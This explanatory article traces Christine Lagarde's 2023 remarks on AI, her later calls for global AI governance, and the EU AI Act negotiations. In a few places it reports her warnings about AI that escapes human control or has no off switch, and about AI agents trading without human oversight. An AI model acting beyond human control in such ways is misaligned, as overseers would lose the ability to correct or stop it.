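# Christine Lagarde's 2023 calls for regulating artificial intelligence

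## What Lagarde said about AI in 2023 and how it was reported

Christine Lagarde is a French lawyer and former politician who has been President of the European Central Bank (ECB), the central bank of the euro area, since November 2019. She spent the first half of her career at the American law firm Baker McKenzie, which she chaired from 1999. She was France's finance minister from 2007 to 2011, then led the International Monetary Fund (IMF) until she moved to the ECB. In 2023 she spoke publicly a few times about generative AI, meaning AI systems that produce text, images, code or other content on request, such as ChatGPT. Her remarks that spring were brief answers to questions, so their meaning depends a good deal on what she was asked and how the press reported her answers.

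The ECB does not make AI law, so anything Lagarde said about rules for AI in general would have been advocacy. The ECB sets interest rates, aiming for 2% inflation over the medium term, and supervises the euro area's large banks. As a supervisor it can examine how a bank uses an AI model, for instance to decide who gets a loan. It can also publish opinions on draft EU laws, but the European Commission proposes those laws, and the European Parliament and the member states' ministers adopt them. Lagarde acknowledged this limit when she wanted legislation on other subjects. In New York in April 2023, an investor asked her about mergers between banks of different European countries. She replied that the EU institutions decide, and "All I can do is push, push, push, push". That September, she told members of the European Parliament that progress on banking union and the digital euro, a proposed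 electronic form of central bank money, "rests in your hands" (*Monetary Dialogue with Christine Lagarde, President of the European Central Bank*, European Parliament, 2023).

Lagarde's first remarks, in Florence on 31 March 2023, came at a busy moment for AI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released its model GPT-4 on 14 March. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. On 30 March the Italian data protection authority adopted an urgent order limiting OpenAI's processing of personal data, which it announced the next day, the day of Lagarde's speech. The Italian article *ChatGPT, dati e identità personale* examines the order. According to *IA generativa*, a set of teaching slides from the University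 of Florence, the authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its algorithms. ChatGPT went offline in Italy and came back on 28 April.

### Florence, 31 March

The Florence event was a public conversation with school students. According to *The President of the European Central Bank guest speaker* (2023), an account by the host, the Osservatorio Permanente Giovani-Editori, more than 400 students came from Italy, Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands, all enrolled in a course on economics and finance. The account also covers Lagarde and a proposal for a survey of financial literacy, but it does not mention AI.

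FIRSTonline, an Italian business news site, reported the AI remark. Asked about artificial intelligence, Lagarde said there was a risk that "this extraordinary innovation will get out of hand". She said it was essential to overcome that risk because people want to control their own destiny and do not want it "governed by an algorithm". The article does not give the question. The order may well have prompted it, since ChatGPT was in the Italian news that day, but the article does not connect the two.

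These two sentences come near the end of a piece of roughly a thousand words, after passages on interest rates, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank, the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, the war in Ukraine, climate change, crypto-assets (privately issued digital tokens such as Bitcoin) and the digital euro. The Spanish outlet Crónica Económica led its own report from Florence with interest rates and inflation.

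The quoted wording is not very reliable. FIRSTonline's English text is a rough translation from Italian that calls Lagarde "he" in several places, a typical error when software translates Italian verbs with no stated subject. If she answered in English or French, the quotations have been translated twice. At least one direct quotation is also wrong on a point of substance. FIRSTonline quotes her as telling the students that inflation "in Italy" had fallen to 6.9%, and gives 5.7% as the country's core rate, which excludes energy and food. Crónica Económica correctly reports both figures as those of the euro area.

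The gist of the AI remark is still not in doubt, because a mistranslation would be unlikely to produce a worry about losing control or a claim that people want to stay in charge. But this text does not show whether she said "will get out of hand" or "could escape us", or how strong the original word for "essential" was. In the remark, Lagarde also names no law or regulator and does not say who should overcome the risk.

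### Washington, 16 April

Two weeks later Lagarde appeared on "Face the Nation", the Sunday political programme of the American network CBS. AI does not come up in any question or answer in the full text, CBS News' *Transcript* (2023). The presenter, Margaret Brennan, asks about the global recovery, a cut in oil output, the recent bank failures, a possible US debt default, and the rivalry between the US and China.

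The programme as broadcast, preserved in CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation" on April 16, 2023* (2023), was shorter and left out the exchange on oil. The longer version has no passage on AI either, so none was cut from the broadcast. CNN (2023) opened its report with Lagarde's "huge confidence" that Washington would not default. She brought up the interview the next day to repeat that point.

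Lagarde discussed AI on CBS News's "Face the Nation" in October 2025, calling it a major transformation that reached everything "from data management to dating". People who remember her discussing AI on the programme may be thinking of this later appearance.

### New York, 17 April

Lagarde made her fullest remarks on AI that spring at an on-the-record meeting of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute. They are also the best documented, since the Council's *C. Peter McColough Series on International Economics With Christine Lagarde* is a transcript of what she said in English. Her prepared speech was about the world economy splitting into rival blocs and how that would affect inflation, the dollar and the euro. She discussed AI only afterwards, in two answers totalling about 250 words out of several thousand.

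Richard Haass, then the institute's president, asked whether the world should adapt its old financial institutions or needed a new Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference that created the IMF and the World Bank. He gave changes in technology as one reason for asking. Lagarde said there was "one revolution which I have not touched on", and that it would change how people do business, how institutions operate and inform their decisions, and "maybe the way decisions are made". She said people had thought of technology as a tool, with human beings on top, but now "we should just be very, very attentive" to what generative AI was going to help produce.

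Lagarde then said that the more global an institution's role, and the more data and hard decisions it has to handle, the more AI should be "leveraged, used, controlled, and put to the service of" those who give the institution its mandate. She added that she was not speaking specifically of the Bretton Woods institutions, and moved on to voting shares at the IMF, which took up more of her answer than AI had.

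This sentence is about large public institutions using AI themselves, and two of its verbs, "leveraged" and "used", support that. In this context, "controlled" is narrower than a demand for regulation. It means that AI serves whoever the institution answers to, which for the IMF would be its member states. That is a view about who should be in charge, and it fits what Lagarde had told the students in Florence. She did not address what companies like OpenAI may build or sell.

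A cybersecurity specialist asked about crypto-assets, and Lagarde replied that legislation was bound to lag behind them and might give them undeserved credibility. At the very end, Haass asked whether the same lag applied to AI, and whether "we ought to be very skeptical at this point of regulating it", at least for purposes within her responsibility. This was the most direct question about regulating AI on record as having been put to her that spring.

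Lagarde did not answer the question. She began "I think we should", broke off, and then said she was no expert in artificial intelligence. She said she tries to read and inform herself, including from people who "being experts themselves, are saying, whoa, watch out". She paraphrased their advice as to hold on, not go too fast, and not transform societies in ways nobody intended. She named none of these experts, but a fair guess is that she meant the signatories of the open letter, since it was less than four weeks old and her paraphrase would serve as a summary of it.

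Lagarde plainly sympathized with the warning, since she chose it as her reply. But she describes the experts as asking to hold on, so quoting this as her own call for a pause would go beyond the transcript. Her silence on Haass's suggestion doesn't show that she supported regulation either.

Lagarde spent the rest of her answer on the digital euro. She said the ECB had asked people in all 27 member states whether they would value a digital means of payment, and they had said yes, provided that it respected their privacy. She introduced this as an "example", so she may have meant that AI, too, should be launched only after the public has been consulted and protections have been built in, but she did not make that connection herself. Haass then closed the meeting because time had run out.

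The press also had other topics to report from that morning. *An economic showdown between the US and China could weaken growth* (Wiseman, 2023), an Associated Press story that *Fortune* carried the same day, focused its headline on the rivalry between the two countries and its effects on growth and inflation.

### The rest of the year

Four months later, Lagarde did discuss generative AI in one prepared text, her 25 August speech at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, where the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City gathers central bankers every summer. In *Policymaking in an age of shifts and breaks* (Lagarde, 2023), she said that the economic regularities on which central banks rely might no longer hold. She described three shifts, in work, energy and geopolitics, and included a short passage on AI under work.

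The tone was quite different from that of the spring. Lagarde said the "generative AI revolution", like all technological revolutions, was likely to destroy some jobs and create others. She cited an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that over 25% of jobs in advanced economies depend on skills that machines could readily take over. She also cited ECB research which found that the occupations more exposed to AI had increased their share of employment in most European countries over the past decade. She took this to refute the idea that AI will "necessarily" lead to a decline in employment. That claim is safe enough, since it denies only that a decline is inevitable. But ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so nearly all of that decade's evidence is about older kinds of AI.

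In this passage, she treated AI as something a central bank has to forecast and did not mention regulation or people losing control of it. News reports gave AI even less prominence. Axios' *In Jackson Hole, central bankers see old economic models failing* (2023) paired artificial intelligence with remote work in a list of shifts, followed by climate change and energy. Reuters' *Global economic transformation risks fuelling inflation* (Koranyi, 2023) opened with protectionism, the energy transition and their effect on prices.

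Lagarde's other public remarks that year mostly left out AI. The ECB's *Interview with Nikkei* (2023), which the Japanese newspaper conducted on 8 May, opens with inflation and does not mention AI, and the same is true of her published interviews with the French newspapers *La Provence* and *Le Figaro*. The exchanges at the September hearing in the European Parliament focused on interest rates, budget rules and the digital euro. This is roughly what one would expect, given that euro area inflation had peaked above 10% the previous October, the ECB was raising rates faster than ever before, and several banks had failed in March.

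Lagarde does not call for AI regulation in any of these texts, and searches in English, French, German and Spanish found no other text from 2023 in which she does. This does not prove that she never did. She holds a press conference after every scheduled rate decision, eight times a year, and she attended other parliamentary hearings and gave other broadcast interviews in 2023. Any of these could contain such a remark, but the claim that she demanded global AI rules in 2023 still needs a dated source.

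Three years later, in June 2026, Lagarde explicitly called for global governance of AI modelled on the Cold War regime against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to The Next Web's *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026). Her Florence and New York answers are compatible with that position but go nowhere near as far, so it would be a mistake to read it into them. *Lagarde says talk of AI bubble misses ‘bigger picture’*, in the trade publication Central Banking (November 2025), describes her as "a former AI sceptic". That label is defensible for the spring of 2023 if "sceptic" means someone who worries about control, but it fits the Jackson Hole speech rather badly.

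## The case for early, international rules and its comparisons

Lagarde's 2023 remarks, made in different places, fit together into an argument for early, international AI rules, though she never set out that argument herself that year. In 2026 she supplied most of what had been missing. At its strongest, the argument goes like this. Generative AI changes how people and institutions make decisions, so its faults can spread into everything those decisions affect. It develops faster than legislatures can pass laws, so a government that waits for clear evidence of harm will act years late. It crosses borders, so no country can protect its citizens with domestic law alone. And people want to stay in control of their own lives, so they won't be content to leave the outcome to chance or to a few companies. Governments should therefore agree on common rules soon, before societies come to depend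 on systems that nobody can easily change.

In New York, Lagarde stated the premise about decisions, though with a "maybe", and in Florence she stated the one about control. She also said that legislatures lag, but she was talking about crypto-assets. For 2023, the premise about borders and the conclusion are both reconstructions. The closest she came to stating them was a general remark in December that countries cooperate when they face challenges beyond their individual capabilities.

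Lagarde (2026) expanded on the premise about borders in *Technology, fragmentation and the new uncertainty*, a lecture she gave in Bologna on 5 March that year. She pointed out that no country makes advanced AI chips alone. China refines around 90% of critical minerals and rare earths, the Dutch company ASML is the sole supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, chip design is concentrated in the United States, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates fabrication. The largest training runs cost close to a billion dollars, which developers can recover only by selling to a world market that divergent national standards would break up. This is a good reason for countries to have the same rules but a weak reason for those rules to be strict, since countries would also be aligned if none of them regulated AI.

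The case for protection depends on another claim she made in Bologna, that no country has an interest in AI systems that destabilise markets, "escape effective human control" or expose its citizens to large-scale fraud. That is surely true, but a shared interest doesn't always require shared rules. A country can do a good deal by itself about fraud against its own citizens, but very little about a dangerous system that someone else has built and lost control of. The argument for international rules is therefore strongest for the most extreme risks, which also have the least evidence behind them.

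The premise that legislatures are slow is more problematic because it can support opposite conclusions. If lawmakers are always behind, they may do well to start early, or to leave the subject alone because whatever they write will be out of date. Lagarde leaned towards the second conclusion on crypto-assets.

### Crypto-assets and the digital euro

In New York, Lagarde was so worried about lagging laws and undeserved credibility that she doubted whether authorities should regulate crypto-assets at all, according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript. She had no objection to people speculating if they were prepared to lose everything, but she worried about young buyers who did not understand what they were getting into.

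She called this her personal view, and it seems inconsistent with her record. In June 2022 she had told members of the European Parliament that the EU's first crypto law, then still a draft, did not go far enough and that a second should cover crypto lending. The Parliament approved the first law three days after the New York meeting. Her doubt in New York looks more like a passing thought than a settled view of new technology.

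Not all of the argument about crypto-assets applies to AI. The lag does, but the worry about credibility mostly doesn't. A crypto token is worth what buyers believe it is worth, so official recognition can itself attract buyers, whereas a chatbot's usefulness doesn't depend on what legislators think of it. Her tolerance of speculators applies least. Someone who buys Bitcoin mainly risks their own money, but someone wrongly refused a loan because of a bank's model, or deceived by a fraudster using a cloned voice, never agreed to take a risk. A person could therefore doubt the wisdom of regulating crypto-assets and still consistently want rules for AI.

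Lagarde did not make this point when Haass asked whether the same lag was a reason to be sceptical of regulating AI. She instead cited the experts' warning about speed and the example of the digital euro.

Lagarde's warning about speed does not settle Haass's question, because he asked about the pace of law and she answered about the pace of technology. If developers slowed down, legislators would have time to catch up. Developers who slowed down voluntarily would need no regulation, but if they refused, a government would have to compel them. That brings back Haass's doubt about whether lawmakers who are behind the technology can regulate it well.

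The comparison with the digital euro has the same gap. The ECB was designing that product itself, so it could spend two years on it, consult the public first, and promise payments that would be "private enough", though not anonymous. It could also promise that nobody would make money from the data, as she said the big technology companies do. A public institution with no competitors or shareholders can choose to consult before it launches. OpenAI faced commercial pressure and had no duty to consult anyone. The example shows how a careful public body launches a technology, but it would be relevant to Haass's question only if somebody could make private companies do the same.

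The digital euro is a better example than Lagarde made it. The ECB has said it will decide whether to issue one only after EU legislators pass a law for it, which the European Commission proposed in June 2023. When a launch has to wait for legislation, slow lawmaking delays the product rather than leaving users unprotected. Governments already require approval before new medicines can be sold. Lagarde did not propose such a requirement for AI, which would protect users in the same way, though it would also delay useful systems along with harmful ones.

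Lagarde drew one other comparison in 2023, at Jackson Hole, where she likened generative AI to earlier technological revolutions. This comparison does not support early rules, because governments let most of those revolutions proceed and passed factory acts and safety laws afterwards.

### Institutions or fixed rules

There is a better answer to Haass in a speech that did not mention AI, so applying it to AI is an inference. In *Governance at a turning point*, Lagarde (2023) spoke to the Académie des sciences morales et politiques in Paris on 4 December about supranational governance, meaning rules or institutions above the level of states, to which states agree to submit. The new challenges she listed for Europeans to face together were security, defence, climate and mass migration.

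She argued that governments can cooperate either through rules that each of them applies or through a central institution, and that rules involve a trade-off between credibility and flexibility. Rigid rules are credible but fail when circumstances change, and making them easy to bend destroys their credibility. An institution can avoid this trade-off if it has a clear mandate and the independence to choose its own means. People trust it because it delivers on the mandate, so it can change its methods without losing their trust.

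She illustrated this with the exchange rate mechanism, which European governments created in the 1970s to keep their currencies stable against one another. At first, a currency could move no more than 2.25% from its central rate. Growing flows of capital and speculation strained the system, governments relaxed it, and by 1993 the margins had reached 15%, too wide to serve as a reference point. Europe then turned to an institution and a single currency. The ECB's treaty sets stable prices as its main goal but gives it discretion over its tools, so it could launch a €1.85 trillion purchase programme in the pandemic without a rule written for it in advance.

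An AI law might apply to every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers would learn to do as much with less, and the threshold would miss models it ought to catch. If legislators kept revising it, companies would lobby over each revision and nobody would plan around the current number. An agency with a mandate to prevent serious harm could change its tests every few months. On this view, the regulatory lag that Haass described is a problem with detailed legislation, and the remedy is for legislators to settle the goal early and leave the details to a body that can move faster.

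This is a good argument, but the exchange-rate example supports it less well than it seems to. The mechanism failed largely because countries that let capital move freely cannot both fix their exchange rates and set their own interest rates. A more flexible manager of the old bands would have had the same problem, which the euro solved by abolishing the national currencies. There is nothing comparable to abolish for AI. The ECB is also unusually easy to hold to its mandate, since anyone can look up the inflation rate. An AI agency would have to weigh privacy, fraud, lost jobs and loss of human control against one another, with no index to show whether it was succeeding. Lagarde made her argument conditional on a clearly defined mandate, which nobody has written for AI.

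Lagarde also spent much of the Paris speech on a weakness of supranational bodies. They are not elected, so their legitimacy depends on a reputation for expertise and impartiality, and she thought the crises of the previous fifteen years had damaged both. Emerging powers see the global bodies as favouring their main stakeholders, and the older powers suspect the newcomers of not playing fair. This weakness is in tension with what she told the students in Florence, because people who do not want an algorithm to govern them may not want a distant committee of experts to do it either.

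Lagarde conceded that new institutions take a lot of political capital and suggested informal ones as a quicker alternative. One of her examples was the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, a voluntary coalition of financial firms. The biggest American banks left its banking arm around the start of 2025, and the arm closed that October. Companies or governments could leave a voluntary code on AI just as easily.

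### Arms control

In Bologna in March 2026, Lagarde discussed cooperation between countries that distrust each other. She proposed three layers: reform of the global institutions, deeper cooperation among allies, and a minimum of cooperation with rivals. She offered Cold War arms control as a "partial precedent" for the third, saying it worked because each side was vulnerable and could check on the other, not because they trusted each other. She thought AI was "more promising ground" than trade in critical materials. She said rivals could negotiate a basic code of conduct, starting with openness about the most dangerous capabilities and ways to manage incidents before they escalate.

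In Venice on 17 June she made a stronger comparison, to the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which The Next Web put in its headline. A Hong Kong financial daily, 信報財經新聞, reports in *拉加德警告AI對金融穩定構成巨大風險* that she asked more loosely for "some form" of global governance similar to the Cold War agreements. Both reports paraphrase this part of the speech, though they quote her at length elsewhere, and they sometimes disagree. The Next Web writes that the ECB had tested 109 banks against an AI-powered cyberattack, while the Hong Kong report mentions only a major cyberattack. The Hong Kong version is probably right, because the scenario in the ECB's 2024 cyber test of 109 banks was not specifically about AI. The exact wording of the comparison therefore deserves little weight.

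Arms control differs from non-proliferation. The Soviet-American arms treaties limited the weapons two rivals could hold. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear powers, and the other states that joined agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate disarmament. Applied literally to AI, the 1968 model would leave the most capable systems with the countries that already have them, which would exclude most of Europe.

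Lagarde can hardly have wanted that. In the same speech, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU: Lagarde says we are deeply vulnerable when it comes to AI*, she complained that Europe relies on a handful of companies in a single country, and cited a 90-minute suspension of access to the most advanced models the previous weekend. She also said in Venice that "we cannot stop artificial intelligence", which is nearly the opposite of a non-proliferation policy. She most likely meant that adversaries once agreed on rules for a dangerous technology and could do so again. If so, the Bologna code of conduct, which is in her own words, is the better guide to her position.

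Lagarde returned to the subject twice in the autumn. On 1 October, at a conference of the European Systemic Risk Board, which she also chairs, she called for global cooperation and warned that AI agents trading without human oversight could amplify market shocks, as Anadolu Ajansı's *ECB Başkanı Christine Lagarde'dan yapay zeka uyarısı* reported. She said about 90% of the euro area's significant banks already use generative AI. On 5 November she said she hoped that the United States and China would join an international framework, and that it would be in place before an accident happened. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Bce: Lagarde, su AI serve un quadro di regole internazionali con Usa e Cina* quotes her on both points. She wanted safeguards for private data and against an AI with no human control and no off switch, and gave the example of an air traffic control system that escapes control after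 malicious interference. She acknowledged that regulation has drawbacks for innovation and competitiveness.

This includes nearly every part of the reconstructed 2023 argument: privacy, human control, borders, and early rules. But there is little precedent for such rules coming before an accident, and Lagarde had said as much herself. In Paris she recalled that Europe centralised banking supervision only after going through a financial crisis without it, and that supranational structures came out of an era of devastating conflict. Similarly, the Non-Proliferation Treaty came six years after the Cuban missile crisis.

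### Banking rules and the chemical weapons ban

Others prefer less dramatic models. Pablo Hernández de Cos, who in January 2024 was governor of the Bank of Spain and chaired the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, proposed that governments use financial regulation as their model. The committee brings together central banks and supervisors, including those of the United States and China. Its members agree on minimum standards, such as how much capital a bank must hold, but the committee has no legal power, so each country writes the standards into its own law.

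The Basel model suits AI in several ways. It needs no treaty, rivals already take part in it, and supervisors can revise a standard when banks find a way round it. It is also closer to Lagarde's daily work than nuclear weapons are. But countries apply the standards unevenly. American regulators had exempted Silicon Valley Bank from the Basel liquidity rule before the bank collapsed in March 2023. Banks also want access to one another's markets, which gives their governments a reason to comply, whereas an AI developer with a large home market or a military customer may have less to lose by staying outside.

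The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers a technology that could not be banned outright, because chemistry is useful everywhere and its knowledge is easy to copy. The convention prohibits toxic chemicals when they are intended as weapons, lists the most worrying substances, and provides for inspections of ordinary industrial plants. By July 2023, governments had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, but Syria's forces kept using chemical weapons after the country joined in 2013. An AI treaty on these lines would ban particular uses and leave the underlying models legal. However, most armies had concluded that chemical weapons were of limited value before they gave them up, and no major government thinks that about AI.

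### Whether a global regime could work

Sceptics of early, international rules have a serious case, starting with politics. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a background briefing for a dialogue in July, found the two countries moving further apart on AI. In September, LaPresse's *AI, l'Onu avverte* (2026) reported that Beijing had dismissed an appeal to slow down as alarmism, while President Trump spoke of a conspiracy against artificial intelligence. Canada's prime minister Mark Carney, a former central banker, shares Lagarde's worry. In November he called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026). But neither he nor Lagarde governs the US or China, the two countries that matter most.

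A country that refuses to slow down AI development may still accept some rules. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was narrow and had no means of verification, but it concerned human control, and Lagarde's Bologna code would start with something of roughly that scope.

Verification is harder for AI than for nuclear material. Inspectors can measure uranium, and nobody can copy it, but a trained AI model is a file, and once it leaks or its developer publishes it, anyone with the right hardware can run it anywhere. Inspectors might be able to detect the training of the largest models, which takes enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. The concentrated supply chain that Lagarde described in Bologna would help them, because a regime could count chips as they leave the few factories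 that make them. But her proposals for the allied layer might work against this. The more allies coordinate export controls and invest together in the next chokepoints, as she wanted, the more reason China has to build a supply chain where outsiders can't count the chips.

Evidence could help resolve some of this disagreement. One useful measure is how long a dangerous capability takes to spread from a leading laboratory to a model that anyone can download. If it takes many years, restricting the spread of models could be worthwhile. For general ability, the delay has lately been about a year or less, which favours the incident procedures of Bologna and the ECB's own tests of whether banks can withstand an attack. Governments could also run trial inspections, in which one willing country hides a large training run and another tries to find it. Repeated failures to find it would rule out anything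 resembling nuclear safeguards, but Basel-style standards could still work for companies that operate openly. The cheapest test of the rivalry would be for the United States and China to agree to notify each other of serious AI incidents, and then to see whether either country reported an embarrassing one.

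## The EU AI Act debate and Lagarde's later stress on adoption

A global regime for AI is still hypothetical, but the EU was already negotiating its own AI law when Lagarde spoke in 2023. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, almost exactly two years before Haass asked her whether lawmakers should be sceptical of regulating AI. The Commission described AI as "a fast evolving family of technologies" in the memorandum accompanying the draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), and by 2023 the technology no longer fit the draft's categories.

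The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Chatbot providers had to ensure that people were informed they were talking to a machine. Most other software, including spam filters, faced no new duties.

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme. The same model could write a poem, rank CVs or give medical advice, and its developer could not know in advance how a customer would use it. The final Act calls this a general-purpose AI model, though in 2023 most people said "foundation model". Rémi Bourgeot, an economist and data scientist interviewed for IRIS's *Generative AI defies Regulatory Attempts* (2023), thought that rules focused on uses were "doomed to run behind technological developments". He doubted that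 a special category for foundation models would help much, since AI techniques were merging and any classification would be hard to maintain. He wanted lawmakers to focus on where training data comes from and how developers handle it, whatever the model or use.

The EU's early start on AI legislation shortened the regulatory lag but did not prevent it. The Commission chose its categories before ChatGPT was released. But because a draft was already under negotiation, legislators could add rules for ChatGPT and its rivals in about a year, much faster than if they had started from nothing.

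### The dispute over general-purpose models

The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. It wanted developers of foundation models to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data and register their models in an EU database. Developers of generative AI would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. The member states' governments had agreed on their own, much vaguer position a week after ChatGPT appeared.

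In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, and would face no penalties at first.

Opponents of regulating the models themselves had a reasonable case. A model does harm when someone uses it, and the Act already covered the dangerous uses. Rules for the model itself would also burden developers whose customers did nothing risky. Compliance costs weigh more on small companies, and Europe's developers were small. France's Mistral AI was seven months old, and Germany's Aleph Alpha was tiny next to Google. No one in 2023 had a settled way to test a general-purpose model for safety, so legislators risked writing an untested method into a law that would be hard to amend.

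Supporters of binding rules replied that the companies using a model often can't fix it. In *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi* (2023), an open letter of 26 November, Fosca Giannotti, Dino Pedreschi, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and many other scientists appealed to the Italian government. They argued that without rules for developers, a small European firm building a product on someone else's model would carry the whole responsibility for complying with the Act, despite having no control over the model. Binding rules would shift part of that burden to the few large developers, most of them outside Europe. The signatories considered voluntary codes insufficient because nobody can penalise a company for breaking one.

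This is the better argument when the defect is in the model. A company that makes a hiring tool can test the tool, but it can't remove a bias from training data it has never seen. The letter's position would help Mistral less, since Mistral would have the same duties as its American rivals.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 that partly met both concerns. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, respect copyright and summarise its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. At the time that probably meant GPT-4 and perhaps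 Google's Gemini, but no European model. France, Germany and Italy kept their codes, but as a way for developers to show that they comply with binding duties, which are enforced by fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

Four days before the deal, Lagarde had argued in Paris that rigid rules fail when circumstances change. A fixed computing threshold could easily have that problem. The negotiators partly allowed for this by letting the Commission change the threshold without a new law and add models that fall below it. The Commission's AI Office, created in 2024, supervises the developers. This arrangement is close to the combination of mandate and discretion she favoured, but the AI Office is part of the Commission and lacks the independence of a central bank.

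### The ECB's opinion of 2021

Lagarde did not mention the Act in any of the 2023 remarks described above. Its omission from her New York remarks is a little surprising, because Haass had asked her directly about regulating AI and she had signed a legal opinion on the draft Act less than sixteen months earlier.

The *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 29 December 2021* (CON/2021/40) is evidence of the ECB's position rather than Lagarde's own. The member states' governments requested it, and the ECB's Governing Council, which includes the heads of the euro area's national central banks, adopted it. Lagarde signed it as President. It contains nothing on general-purpose models, since it came eleven months before ChatGPT.

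The ECB welcomed a uniform law on trustworthy AI, but much of its opinion concerns duties it did not want. It asked legislators to state clearly that it would not be a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on sale meet legal requirements. Bank supervision protects the soundness of banks, whereas market surveillance would protect people from abusive AI systems. For the same reason, the ECB did not want its yearly review of banks to become a check on whether credit-scoring systems treat applicants fairly, and it suggested that other authorities do that. Two years before Lagarde praised independent institutions in her Paris speech, the ECB also invited legislators to consider an independent EU authority for AI in the future.

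The ECB also wanted lighter treatment for simple credit scoring. Many banks use logistic regression, a statistical formula that turns facts such as income and debt into a probability of default. The draft would have classed this as high-risk, along with far more complicated systems. The ECB proposed exempting such methods when humans supervise them and their effect on the applicant's score is minor. It also asked legislators to delay the high-risk duties for credit scoring until the Commission had published common specifications.

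Elsewhere, the ECB wanted the draft to be stricter. It noted that an authority's power to recall a product might not stop a bank from using a system it had built for its own use. It also worried that standards bodies with a broad mandate could weaken the requirements.

The final Act makes national authorities responsible for market surveillance of banks' high-risk AI systems, as the ECB wanted. It also keeps credit scoring in the high-risk class, with no exemption for simple formulas.

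### Whether rules hold Europe back

Lagarde's public comments turned to adoption in 2025. In *The transformative power of AI* (Lagarde, 2025), delivered in Frankfurt on 1 April, she said that Europe was still suffering from its slowness with the internet. The technology sector accounted for around two-thirds of the productivity gap that had opened with the United States since 2000. She said that whether AI would help Europe catch up depended on "funding, regulation and energy".

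Her figures support the point about funding better than the point about regulation. Investors put around €33 billion into EU AI companies between 2018 and 2023, against more than €120 billion in the United States. But the AI Act entered into force only in August 2024, so its obligations cannot explain that gap. The prospect of the law may have deterred some investors after 2021, but it is impossible to tell from a six-year total. The EU also had about a quarter as many dedicated data-centre sites as the United States, a gap she discussed as a matter of investment.

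Lagarde cited ECB research which found that regulation and weak institutions are especially damaging to high-tech sectors. If the average EU country's institutions performed as well as the best, the share of investment going to AI-intensive sectors would rise by more than 10 percentage points. That gain would come from better institutions, including courts that can protect a company's AI prompts, and not from fewer rules. The research also can't measure the AI Act's economic effect, because it compares EU countries with one another and the Act is the same law in all of them.

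In the same speech, Lagarde said that Europe must "simplify complex digital regulations", which could well include the AI Act. But she also wanted regulation that would protect personal data while letting companies pool data for training. She was asking for different rules, and for fewer in some areas, but she did not say which existing ones should be removed.

She returned to the subject in Bratislava on 24 November 2025, in a second speech called *The transformative power of AI* (Lagarde, 2025), subtitled "Europe's moment to act". She said Europe needed to "remove all the obstacles" to embracing AI. Five days earlier, the Commission had proposed its "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify EU digital law. Euronews (2025) reported that it would postpone the duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess CVs and loan applications, from August 2026 to December 2027.

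Lagarde mentioned neither the AI Act nor the Commission's proposal in her speech, although it is easily read as support for the Commission. TechCentral.ie's *ECB President Lagarde warns slow adoption of AI could harm Europe* (2025) reported the speech and the proposal together, along with privacy advocates' objection that the changes would weaken the protection of Europeans' data. The barriers she listed were high energy costs, capital markets that fail to fund risky companies, and regulations that "remain fragmented". Regulation is fragmented when rules differ between countries, and one purpose of the AI Act was to prevent 27 different national laws. RTÉ's *EU missing the boat on AI, jeopardising its future, Lagarde warns* summarised her request well as "more uniform regulation". The complaint about overregulation in an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily comes from proponents of AI, not from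 her.

Two other passages in the speech are hard to reconcile with a simple case for deregulation. She said European firms were already adopting generative AI on a similar scale to American ones, which suggests that EU law had not much hindered ordinary use, although the high-risk duties had yet to apply. Her wish for Europe to "enforce interoperability and open standards", so that customers could switch between large models, would mean more regulation of AI companies.

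Lagarde ended by saying that AI would probably arrive sooner than "our institutions and regulations are prepared for". She had raised this regulatory lag before, but in Bratislava she treated it as a reason to remove obstacles to AI.

### Fragmented markets and foreign AI

In *Panel remarks about the European economy* (Lagarde, 2026), given in Geneva in August 2026, Lagarde named two barriers to the spread of AI, national divisions in the EU's single market and in its capital markets, but did not include AI rules.

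As evidence on the single market, Lagarde cited a study of how firms react to their competitors. When a euro area firm believes that the share of domestic competitors investing in AI has risen by one percentage point, its own expected AI investment rate rises by about 0.6 points. The effect largely stops at national borders. Legal barriers would explain this, but so would language or managers' greater knowledge of nearby rivals. On capital, growing EU companies raise about as much as San Francisco ones in their first five years but roughly 50% less by the tenth year, and 12% of the EU companies have moved abroad. These figures cover all kinds of growing companies and point to a shortage of later funding much more than to AI law.

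Vasques and Bertuzzi's *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU* connected her remarks with reforms then under negotiation, including EU Inc., an optional legal form that would let companies operate across the EU under a single set of rules. Legislators could pass EU Inc. without changing any safeguard in the AI Act.

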